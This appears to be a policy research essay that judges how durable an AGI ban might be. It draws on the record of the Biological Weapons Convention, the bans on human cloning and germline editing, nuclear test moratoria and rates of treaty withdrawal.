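The treaty could survive Soviet cheating because a breach of a weapons ban is often reversible. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against the West. American and European money later helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and the weapons do not appear to have spread from there to other countries. One member cheated for two decades and then mostly stopped, but the world still has few biological weapons, which was most of the treaty's purpose.

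A ban on AGI has no such margin for violations if the aim is that nobody ever builds it. One successful breach would defeat that aim, even if the treaty stayed in force for another century. A country can, however, cheat for a long time without getting what it wants. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains after almost two decades of work on genetic engineering, although Davis judges the genetic work in the laboratory very successful. The gap between a laboratory result and a stockpile is reassuring for a weapons treaty, but an AI ban would fail as soon as a laboratory built AGI.

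The speed of the response would also matter much more under an AI moratorium. About 15 months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first Western visit to a Biopreparat site, which was slow but tolerable for germ weapons. In Gan's model of a pause, a country that cheated could reach the frontier within a year, so inspectors who took 15 months to arrive would find the work finished.

Advocates of an AI ban can fairly reply that they would not copy the BWC. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on inspecting chips, which are easier to count than bacteria. Good inspections should make evasion less likely. They may also make the ban more likely to lapse, since they would expose the kind of violations that BWC members have been able to deny or ignore, and a country caught cheating might leave. Inspections would probably still help on balance, because governments can reimpose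 a lapsed ban if nobody has built AGI in the meantime, but no ban can prevent AGI after a secret project has built it.

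## Are the bans on human cloning and germline editing holding?

The ban on human cloning seems to be holding, mostly because cloning is still dangerous and few people want it. The ban on editing the genes of future children failed once, in 2018. Several governments have tightened it since, but start-ups now have money to challenge it. Private customers might pay for cloning or editing, which was never true of germ weapons. No worldwide treaty covers either practice, so both bans rest on a mix of national laws, professional rules and European agreements.

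### Cloning since Dolly

To clone a person, scientists would take the nucleus of one of their body cells, put it into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and implant the resulting embryo in a womb. The child would be that person's genetic twin, born years later. In February 1997, Scottish researchers showed that an adult mammal could be cloned when they announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.

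Governments reacted quickly. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol banning it. Japan banned it in 2000 and Britain in 2001, each with prison terms of up to ten years. The US Congress never passed a ban. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but senators could not agree whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research.

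The same dispute sank a global treaty against cloning babies, even though nearly every government wanted to forbid it. UN members began discussing a treaty in 2001, but the Bush administration and its allies insisted on banning research cloning too. The General Assembly settled for the non-binding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on members to prohibit all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that each government can interpret as it likes. BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that Britain voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly allow research cloning, and said its scientists would carry on as before.

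Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never allowed a DNA test.

The law is probably only part of the reason there are no verified human clones. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, and many states have none either, yet no verified clone has been born there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, says that anyone attempting it would need its permission, which weakens this evidence. But a determined doctor could have gone to a country with no rules at all.

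Safety is a better explanation. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and primates proved harder. Researchers in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by this method in 2018. They transferred 79 embryos made with fetal cells into 21 surrogates and got two healthy macaques. They also transferred 181 embryos made with adult cells, which most customers for human cloning would want, into 42 surrogates. This led to two live births, but both infants soon died. In 2024 a team that included some of the same researchers reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, the only survivor from 113 embryos. They had given the cloned embryo the outer cells of an ordinary one so that it would form a normal placenta. A human programme with similar results would need dozens of surrogates and would probably lead to many miscarriages and some infant deaths.

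Demand is also weak. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different child. Some people pay around $50,000 to clone their dog, so there might be a small market for human cloning if it were safe. Scientists had much less reason to clone embryos for research after 2006, when Japanese researchers found a way to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells without making an embryo.

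Nearly 30 years without a verified clone is weak evidence that such a ban could last, because hardly anyone was trying to clone humans. Even if people had been trying all that time, the record would be compatible with a yearly risk of failure as high as 10%, since a ban with that risk would have about a 5% chance of lasting 29 years.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable, or germline, editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Doctors already legally edit patients' body cells to treat sickle cell disease, but those changes are not inherited. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the cut.

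By 2015 germline editing was close enough to use that scientists held an international summit about it. In a non-binding statement, the organisers said that nobody should attempt heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV and edited their embryos anyway. He injected them with CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The medical case was poor, because clinics can already stop a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. One of the twins also seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, which would leave her with little or no resistance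 to the virus. In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, he called the three children "healthy, beautiful babies", but as of June nobody had independently evaluated them (Zimmer, 2026).

A journalist, Antonio Regalado, exposed He Jiankui's trial before the Chinese authorities caught it. He found it in an online registry in November 2018 and published the story, and within hours He Jiankui released publicity videos he had already prepared. Several American scientists had known of his plans and not raised the alarm. He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he would have revealed the work eventually. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have had good reason to stay quiet, and might have kept the secret for years.

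Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, as *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court found that he had forged ethics documents, convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

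The rule stayed in force after it was broken, as the ban on germ weapons did after the Soviet Union violated it. Three edited children did not make heritable editing a normal part of medicine, so governments could punish the offender and keep the rule. But if the rule's purpose had been to prevent any edited child from being born, it would have failed about three years after the summit.

### Tighter rules since 2018

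China changed its criminal code in 2021 so that anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. A 2024 guideline also bars clinical research on germline editing, but it says officials could consider such research once scientists understand the risks and there is "broad social consensus", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*.

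On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, while still allowing basic research, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026). Japan's guidelines already forbade implanting them but carried no penalties, as Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025) explains.

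The best available count of national policies is from 2020. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. The count includes guidelines as well as statutes, so some of these prohibitions may be no stronger than the one He Jiankui ignored.

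South Africa may have been the first country to move toward permitting heritable editing. Its guidelines published in May 2024 set out conditions for research on it, and *South Africa amended its research guidelines* (Baylis and Hasson, 2024) argued that the new wording appeared to permit the creation of genetically edited children. BioNews' *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing* was more cautious, saying that the guidelines left room for research under strict ethical review but that no country yet explicitly allowed clinical use.

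The American ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. The ban is a rider of about 100 words, attached to a spending bill, that stops the FDA from considering any proposal for such a pregnancy. Congress has renewed it for about a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. Without the rider, companies could apply to the FDA, though they would still need its approval.

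### The challenge from start-ups

For several years after He's arrest, almost nobody openly tried to make edited babies. But in 2025 a company called Preventive raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic disease, and it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

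Two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed because of money trouble and internal conflict, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, started a successor called Origin Genomics in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was still testing its technique on cells in September. The Center's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reported that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a legal route around the federal prohibition.

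Embryo editing has also improved. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome. In 2026 Egli's team tried base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter instead of cutting both strands. They altered two genes, sometimes both in the same embryo, and found none of the extensive damage they saw before.

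Some embryos still ended up as mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells. This is a hard problem for clinics, which can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may not match the rest. When the study appeared in Nature in September, its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said many safety questions still had to be answered before anyone could consider clinical use (IOCB Prague, *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, 2026). Nucleus Genomics, a company that already screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, is sponsoring the next stage of the research.

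Scientific societies responded to the start-ups by asking for a longer halt. In May 2025 three groups representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They want stronger national laws, no funding or academic credit for anyone who breaks the rules, and limits on access to equipment and materials. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November and asked for safety data from several generations of primates first. Macaques take about four years to mature, so meeting that condition alone could take the full ten years.

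These societies have their own reason to support the ban. Their members sell or develop treatments that edit body cells, and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage public trust in the whole field. Patent holders also help. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing, forbids its commercial licensees to use it on the human germline. Much of the neighbouring industry therefore currently supports the ban, which makes it easier to enforce.

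### Refusal, or lack of temptation?

Optimists about bans can point out that heritable editing has been technically possible for about a decade and that rich investors want it, yet governments have mostly responded by making it punishable by prison. Japan passed its law just as the technique was becoming more precise. On this reading, societies can refuse a lucrative technology for decades because they find it repugnant or fear where it leads.

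A sceptic would reply that there has been very little demand for germline editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant a healthy one. Editing would mainly benefit couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that put births to such couples at fewer than a dozen a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India are in this position for the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay for a start-up's research.

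If there is a large market, it is for enhancement. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that editing had no real benefit for disease and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Nobody can sell that yet, because hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait like intelligence, and Egli thinks the limit for one embryo may be about five edits. Rich countries have therefore given up almost nothing by keeping the ban so far, and the sceptic's reading fits the record better.

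He Jiankui's case shows that danger does not deter everyone, so the threat of punishment and disgrace must also be holding some scientists back. One columnist, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, described scientists who privately favour looser rules but are too timid to say so in public. But people who keep quiet because they expect disapproval may speak up quickly once a few respected colleagues do.

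Safer editing would help show why governments ban it. If they object on principle, they would probably keep their bans even after animal studies showed that editing was about as safe as ordinary IVF. Congress would keep renewing its rider, and countries that attracted offshore clinics would close them. If the bans depend on the technique being unattractive, some government would probably soon make an exception for couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy child of their own. Pressure would then build to widen the exception. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, already thinks it would be reasonable to extend safe editing to older women who produce only a few embryos. Edits that lower the risk of common conditions such as heart disease might come next, and one of the two genes that Egli's team altered affects cholesterol.

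Mitochondrial replacement is a partial test of whether such bans hold. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Doctors can prevent some severe diseases by combining the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg, but this also makes a heritable change. Britain had banned the technique, but Parliament legalised it in 2015 after expert reviews found no evidence that it was unsafe, and by July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. The United States still blocks it. The British decision supports the sceptic, because Parliament lifted the ban once the technique looked safe enough and some families had no good substitute. But the exception has stayed narrow for more than ten years, and Britain still bans editing the nuclear DNA of an embryo that will become a child.

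Demand for germline editing may also grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that gene therapy keeps more people with inherited diseases alive, and they can still pass on their mutations. If two people have been treated for sickle cell disease, any child they have together will inherit it, so testing their embryos would not help.

Estimates differ on how soon the bans will face a real test. Amato said in June 2025 that the technique was three to five years from clinical use, so some government could be deciding whether to allow a first exception by 2030. The three societies expect the safety research alone to take much more than a decade. If they are right, the bans could look secure until the late 2030s without anyone having had much reason to break them.

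## Why have nuclear tests almost stopped without a treaty in force?

Nuclear tests have almost stopped because the leading nuclear powers can do without them, a worldwide network of sensors would detect all but the smallest, and no government wants to be blamed for resuming them first. Governments carried out 2,046 tests between 1945 and 1996 and only ten since, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would forbid every nuclear explosion, has never entered into force. Almost the opposite happened with the Biological Weapons Convention, which was legally binding while the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

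### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work. By the mid-1950s the tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and thousands of scientists were petitioning for a halt. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated a ban in Geneva.

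The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had not signed an agreement to stop testing. Time's *The Atom* reported that the Americans and British pledged not to test for one year, provided the Soviets set off no detectable explosions. In 1959 Moscow promised not to test until somebody else did. Time observed that Washington then had to either risk the "propaganda loss" of starting first or let the pause continue. President Dwight Eisenhower let the American pledge expire at the end of 1959 but still did not test. No country tested in 1959, and only France, a new nuclear power outside the arrangement, tested in 1960.

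The pause ended with almost no warning on 30 August 1961, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It gave the Berlin crisis as its reason, which the White House (1961) called a pretext. The United States resumed underground tests in September. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Time reported in 1962 that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that the Soviets were catching up in many areas. American officials had also wanted to test, and Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, blame pressure on both sides for ending the moratorium.

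The two sides had agreed to stop explosions but not preparations for them, and the Soviets had evidently been preparing for some time. President John F. Kennedy then insisted that any new agreement include inspections for preparations as well as tests. A halt to training AI models would have the same weakness if governments could keep stockpiling chips and planning the next run.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1974

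Kennedy's negotiators wanted a complete ban but could not agree with the Soviet Union on inspections. They settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China never joined, as TASS, the Russian state news agency, notes. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race, because its members tested underground.

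In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It entered into force only in 1990, after they negotiated stronger checks on compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Weapons designers could still develop new warheads using tests below the limit.

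The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* give these totals:

| Period | Tests | Average per year | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 298 | 21 | None until late 1958 |
| 1959–1963 | 302 | 60 | Voluntary moratorium until September 1961 |
| 1964–1990 | 1,411 | 52 | Ban on tests above ground, then the 150-kiloton limit |
| 1991–1996 | 35 | 6 | National moratoria |
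| 1997–November 2026 | 10 | 0.3 | National moratoria and a treaty not in force |

Testing was most intense in the five years that included the first moratorium. Governments carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. Neither of the early treaties reduced the number of tests much, and it fell steeply only when governments began to stop testing altogether.

### How the main testers stopped

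Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted his country's nuclear tests unilaterally in 1985. The United States kept testing, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviets resumed in 1987. Protesters in Kazakhstan, where many of the Soviet tests took place, then forced Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. Gorbachev announced a second moratorium in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress passed a nine-month halt, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law.

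In 1993, President Bill Clinton extended the American moratorium on the condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, but the United States still did not. France broke its own moratorium in 1995. Consumers around the world boycotted French goods, and President Jacques Chirac ended the test series after six explosions. China carried out its last declared test in July 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996, after the UN General Assembly had approved it by 158 votes to 3. American officials had at one point wanted it to last only ten years, but they accepted a permanent ban in January 1995. Entry into force proved harder, because 44 named countries with nuclear technology must ratify the treaty first. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and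 India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998, counting simultaneous explosions as one test, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. These ten are the only known tests since the CTBT opened for signature, and no country is known to have tested after signing it. Signing carries some legal weight, because a signatory should not defeat the purpose of a treaty it still intends to join. But the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty, acknowledges in *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) that the ban rests on voluntary compliance until the treaty enters into force.

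### Why restraint held

A country that tested a bomb of any size would almost certainly be caught. The CTBTO already runs more than 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. More than 100 of the facilities detected North Korea's 2017 test within hours.

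Engineers designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and improvements have since lowered the threshold to about half a kiloton. A government could probably hide a smaller explosion, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. But weapons designers learn relatively little from very small tests. When a researcher suggested that North Korea had secretly tested in 2010, seismologists at Columbia University ruled out any explosion larger than one ton unless it had been muffled. The Arms Control Association notes that a test that small could not have advanced North Korea's understanding. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that countries had limited ability to conduct useful tests in secret.

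The leading powers also had good substitutes for testing. US laboratories check computer simulations of ageing warheads against data from the country's 1,030 explosions. They also carry out subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the nuclear powers do not count them as tests. TASS counts more than 30 such experiments by the United States during its moratorium. The Academy reported in 2002 and 2012 that the country did not need explosive tests to keep its arsenal reliable.

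Countries with less test data give up more when testing stops. China has carried out 45 tests, about one for every 23 American ones. Without new tests, nuclear powers cannot be fully confident in new designs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017). The Center argues elsewhere that a ban puts countries with no weapons at an even greater disadvantage. A ban would not necessarily stop a crude first bomb, since the United States used its Hiroshima design without testing it. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. The test ban therefore protects the American lead, although the Senate has refused to ratify it.

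A ban on AGI would also tend to preserve the leaders' position, but it would be harder to find them a safe substitute for the banned work. Simulations can show that old warheads still work without exploding them, but small training experiments allowed under an AI ban could improve the methods for building AGI and so bring it closer.

A country that tests first also faces political backlash. France faced a boycott in 1995, India and Pakistan met worldwide condemnation in 1998, and the UN Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea in 2009. None of this stopped governments that badly wanted to test, but it probably mattered more to the large powers, which had little to gain from another test and could see that their rivals would respond.

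### Strain since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short of entering into force. Russia remains a signatory, and its foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the country was still observing its voluntary moratorium, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*МИД*, 2026).

The larger shock came in late October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discussed a few days later. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Explanations from the vice-president and the defence secretary did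 not clarify what he meant.

Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). In early 2026 his administration specifically accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, explained in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the CTBTO and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. The stations recorded an event, but their data cannot show whether it was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force.

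This uncertainty is dangerous because the main powers mostly promise not to be the first to test. Such promises are stable while everyone believes nobody has tested, but much less so once one government decides a rival is cheating. The American law of 1992 worked the same way, barring tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India met that condition by testing in 1998, so American restraint has since depended largely on presidents' choices and on whether Congress would fund a test.

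Some of the responses in 2026 were meant to reduce the doubt. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, announced on 30 September that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the experiment imitated the kind of muffled explosion that China is alleged to be hiding. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

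Other governments kept the option of testing open. North Korea dismissed an international call to stop testing as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026). On 15 November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026). The next day Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, told Kommersant that he was alarmed when states considered testing again.

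As of mid-November 2026, the threats had not led to any nuclear test that a government had declared or the network had confirmed. The last such test was North Korea's on 3 September 2017, and the gap that followed is the longest since testing began in 1945.

Thirty years with almost no nuclear tests is good evidence that a norm can work without binding law, at least among governments that have little use for what it forbids. It is much weaker evidence that such a norm will last indefinitely. If the CTBT were in force, a member would have to give six months' notice before leaving. Without it, an American, Russian or Chinese leader could order a test without leaving any treaty, and the others would probably follow. An AI moratorium that relied on mutual restraint between the United States and China would have the same weakness, and each new leader would have to decide again whether to keep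 it.

### Seismic waves and data centres

The test ban can be enforced largely because foreign scientists can detect an underground nuclear explosion without anyone's permission, by recording the waves it sends thousands of kilometres through the Earth. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a forbidden model or running a legal one for customers. Inspectors could find a large site from its power use and heat, but they would need some access to its chips or their records to learn which it was doing.

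Governments have found that kind of access hard to grant. Disputes over on-site inspections prevented a complete test ban in 1963, and the inspections in the CTBT remain unavailable 30 years after diplomats agreed on them. About 250 specialists spent the autumn of 2026 rehearsing an inspection in the Namibian desert, with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It was the third full rehearsal since 2008. Inspections may still be politically possible, since Washington and Moscow accepted stronger checks for the 150-kiloton limit in 1990. But that took them 16 years, during which they could still monitor tests with seismometers.

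The explosions that the test ban's sensors miss are mostly too small to be of much military use, and a half-kiloton test will be no more useful in 2050 than it is now. But better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability, so a training run of a size that didn't matter when a ban began could produce AGI a few decades later.

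## How much can past bans tell us about a ban on AI?

The record of arms treaties suggests that a ban on AI would have a two or three percent chance each year of losing a member or ending, at least in its first few decades. The record is almost no help in predicting whether a ban would last for centuries, because no modern ban is that old. AI also differs from germ weapons, cloning and nuclear tests, mostly in ways that would make a ban harder to keep.

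### How often countries leave treaties

Countries rarely leave treaties, though they do so more often than lawyers used to assume. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) used records from the United Nations and other bodies that register treaties to count 32,021 ratifications of multilateral treaties and 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004. In most five-year periods, exits equalled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications up to then, or very roughly 0.2% a year for each membership. A later count, covering a different set of treaties from 1945 to 2010, has only 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications, so even the rough size of the rate depends on what one counts.

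Most treaties go a long time before any member leaves. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. This means a treaty has about a 0.3% chance each year of losing its first member. Exits cluster because a few treaties turn out badly for many members at once.

Helfer's figures have gaps that matter for an AI ban. They leave out two-party treaties, which governments end much more often, as well as threats to withdraw and notices that governments retracted before they took effect, such as North Korea's in 1993. They also leave out countries that stay in a treaty and cheat. Withdrawing from an obsolete agreement counts the same as a nuclear power withdrawing from an arms treaty. And many treaties require so little of their members that none has a reason to leave.

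### How long international organisations last

An AI ban would probably need an intergovernmental organisation to run its inspections, and such organisations often don't last. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, which understates how long organisations last because it excludes those that still existed. Nearly half of the 218 had merged with another body or passed their work to a successor.

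Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which implies that an organisation had about a 0.6% chance of ending each year. One survivor is the Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated mail between countries since 1874. But every country wants its mail to arrive, whereas a ban requires its members to give up something they may want. Security organisations have survived less well than most, at least if those with successors are counted as surviving.

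International organisations die in waves. About 29% of those in existence died in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s, so one decade like the 1940s is as dangerous as nearly seven like the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading factor. A ban that looked safe in a calm decade could therefore face most of its risk in the next crisis.

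*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leaves, but that they tend to survive when the leading power in a region withdraws. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. This gives little reassurance about an AI ban, because a leading power could build AGI before it returned.

### How arms treaties have ended

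Arms treaties resemble an AI ban more closely than the average treaty does, and they fail more often than average. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight agreements, six on weapons and two on the environment, as models for an agreement to limit AI. None of the eight specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty should end. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single member.

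The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Under Article XXIII, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the limits would last until at least the end of 1936, and any one power could end them for everyone then or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan wanted a fleet as large as the others'. According to its statement, published by the US State Department, it asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934) records that Japan gave notice alone that day. The treaty therefore ended on the earliest possible date, after just over 13 years in force, not the 24 that Finke's appendix implies. In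 November 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the old limit.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lasted 30 years. President George W. Bush justified withdrawing in 2002 by arguing that the treaty stopped the US government from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty allowed withdrawal in response to "extraordinary events", a clause that was easy to use because the party that wanted to leave was the only judge of whether any had occurred.

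New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant. Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The two governments had still not begun talks on a replacement by late September, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

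North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many members, including the United States, do not recognise the withdrawal, but that has made no practical difference to North Korea's arsenal.

The landmine ban lost five members in about two months. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have left, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia never joined. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020.

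This table covers the six weapons treaties in Finke's survey, plus New START and the landmine ban. A treaty counts as failed once it loses a member or ends.

| Treaty | In force | First failure | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice, ending it for everyone | 13 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | North Korea left in 2003 | 33 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States left, ending it | 30 |
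| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | None | 51 so far |
| START I, the forerunner of New START | 1994–2009 | It expired | 15 |
| Landmine ban | 1999– | Three Baltic states left in December 2025 | 27 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired | 15 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021– | None (no nuclear power has joined) | 6 so far |

Six failures in 190 treaty-years is a rate of about 3% a year, roughly ten times the rate for treaties in general. With so few cases, the data fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%. At 3% a year, a ban would have about a 5% chance of going a century without a failure.

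Drafters could lower the risk of withdrawal by leaving out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause, unless they evidently meant to allow it. The founders of the United Nations left one out of its Charter, partly because Germany, Italy and Japan had left the League of Nations. But Helfer points out that strict exit rules may keep countries from joining, or lead them to break the rules if compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected. An AI ban without an exit clause would be less likely to lapse but more likely to be evaded. That is probably worse overall, since an open withdrawal at least warns the other members.

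Finke would include an exit clause, with four months' notice, only if a country outside the agreement might be able to build advanced AI. The notice period is based on the fastest recorded construction of a leading data centre. Finke also recommends that the first agreement end after five years, during which a new body would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

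### What 51 years without a withdrawal can prove

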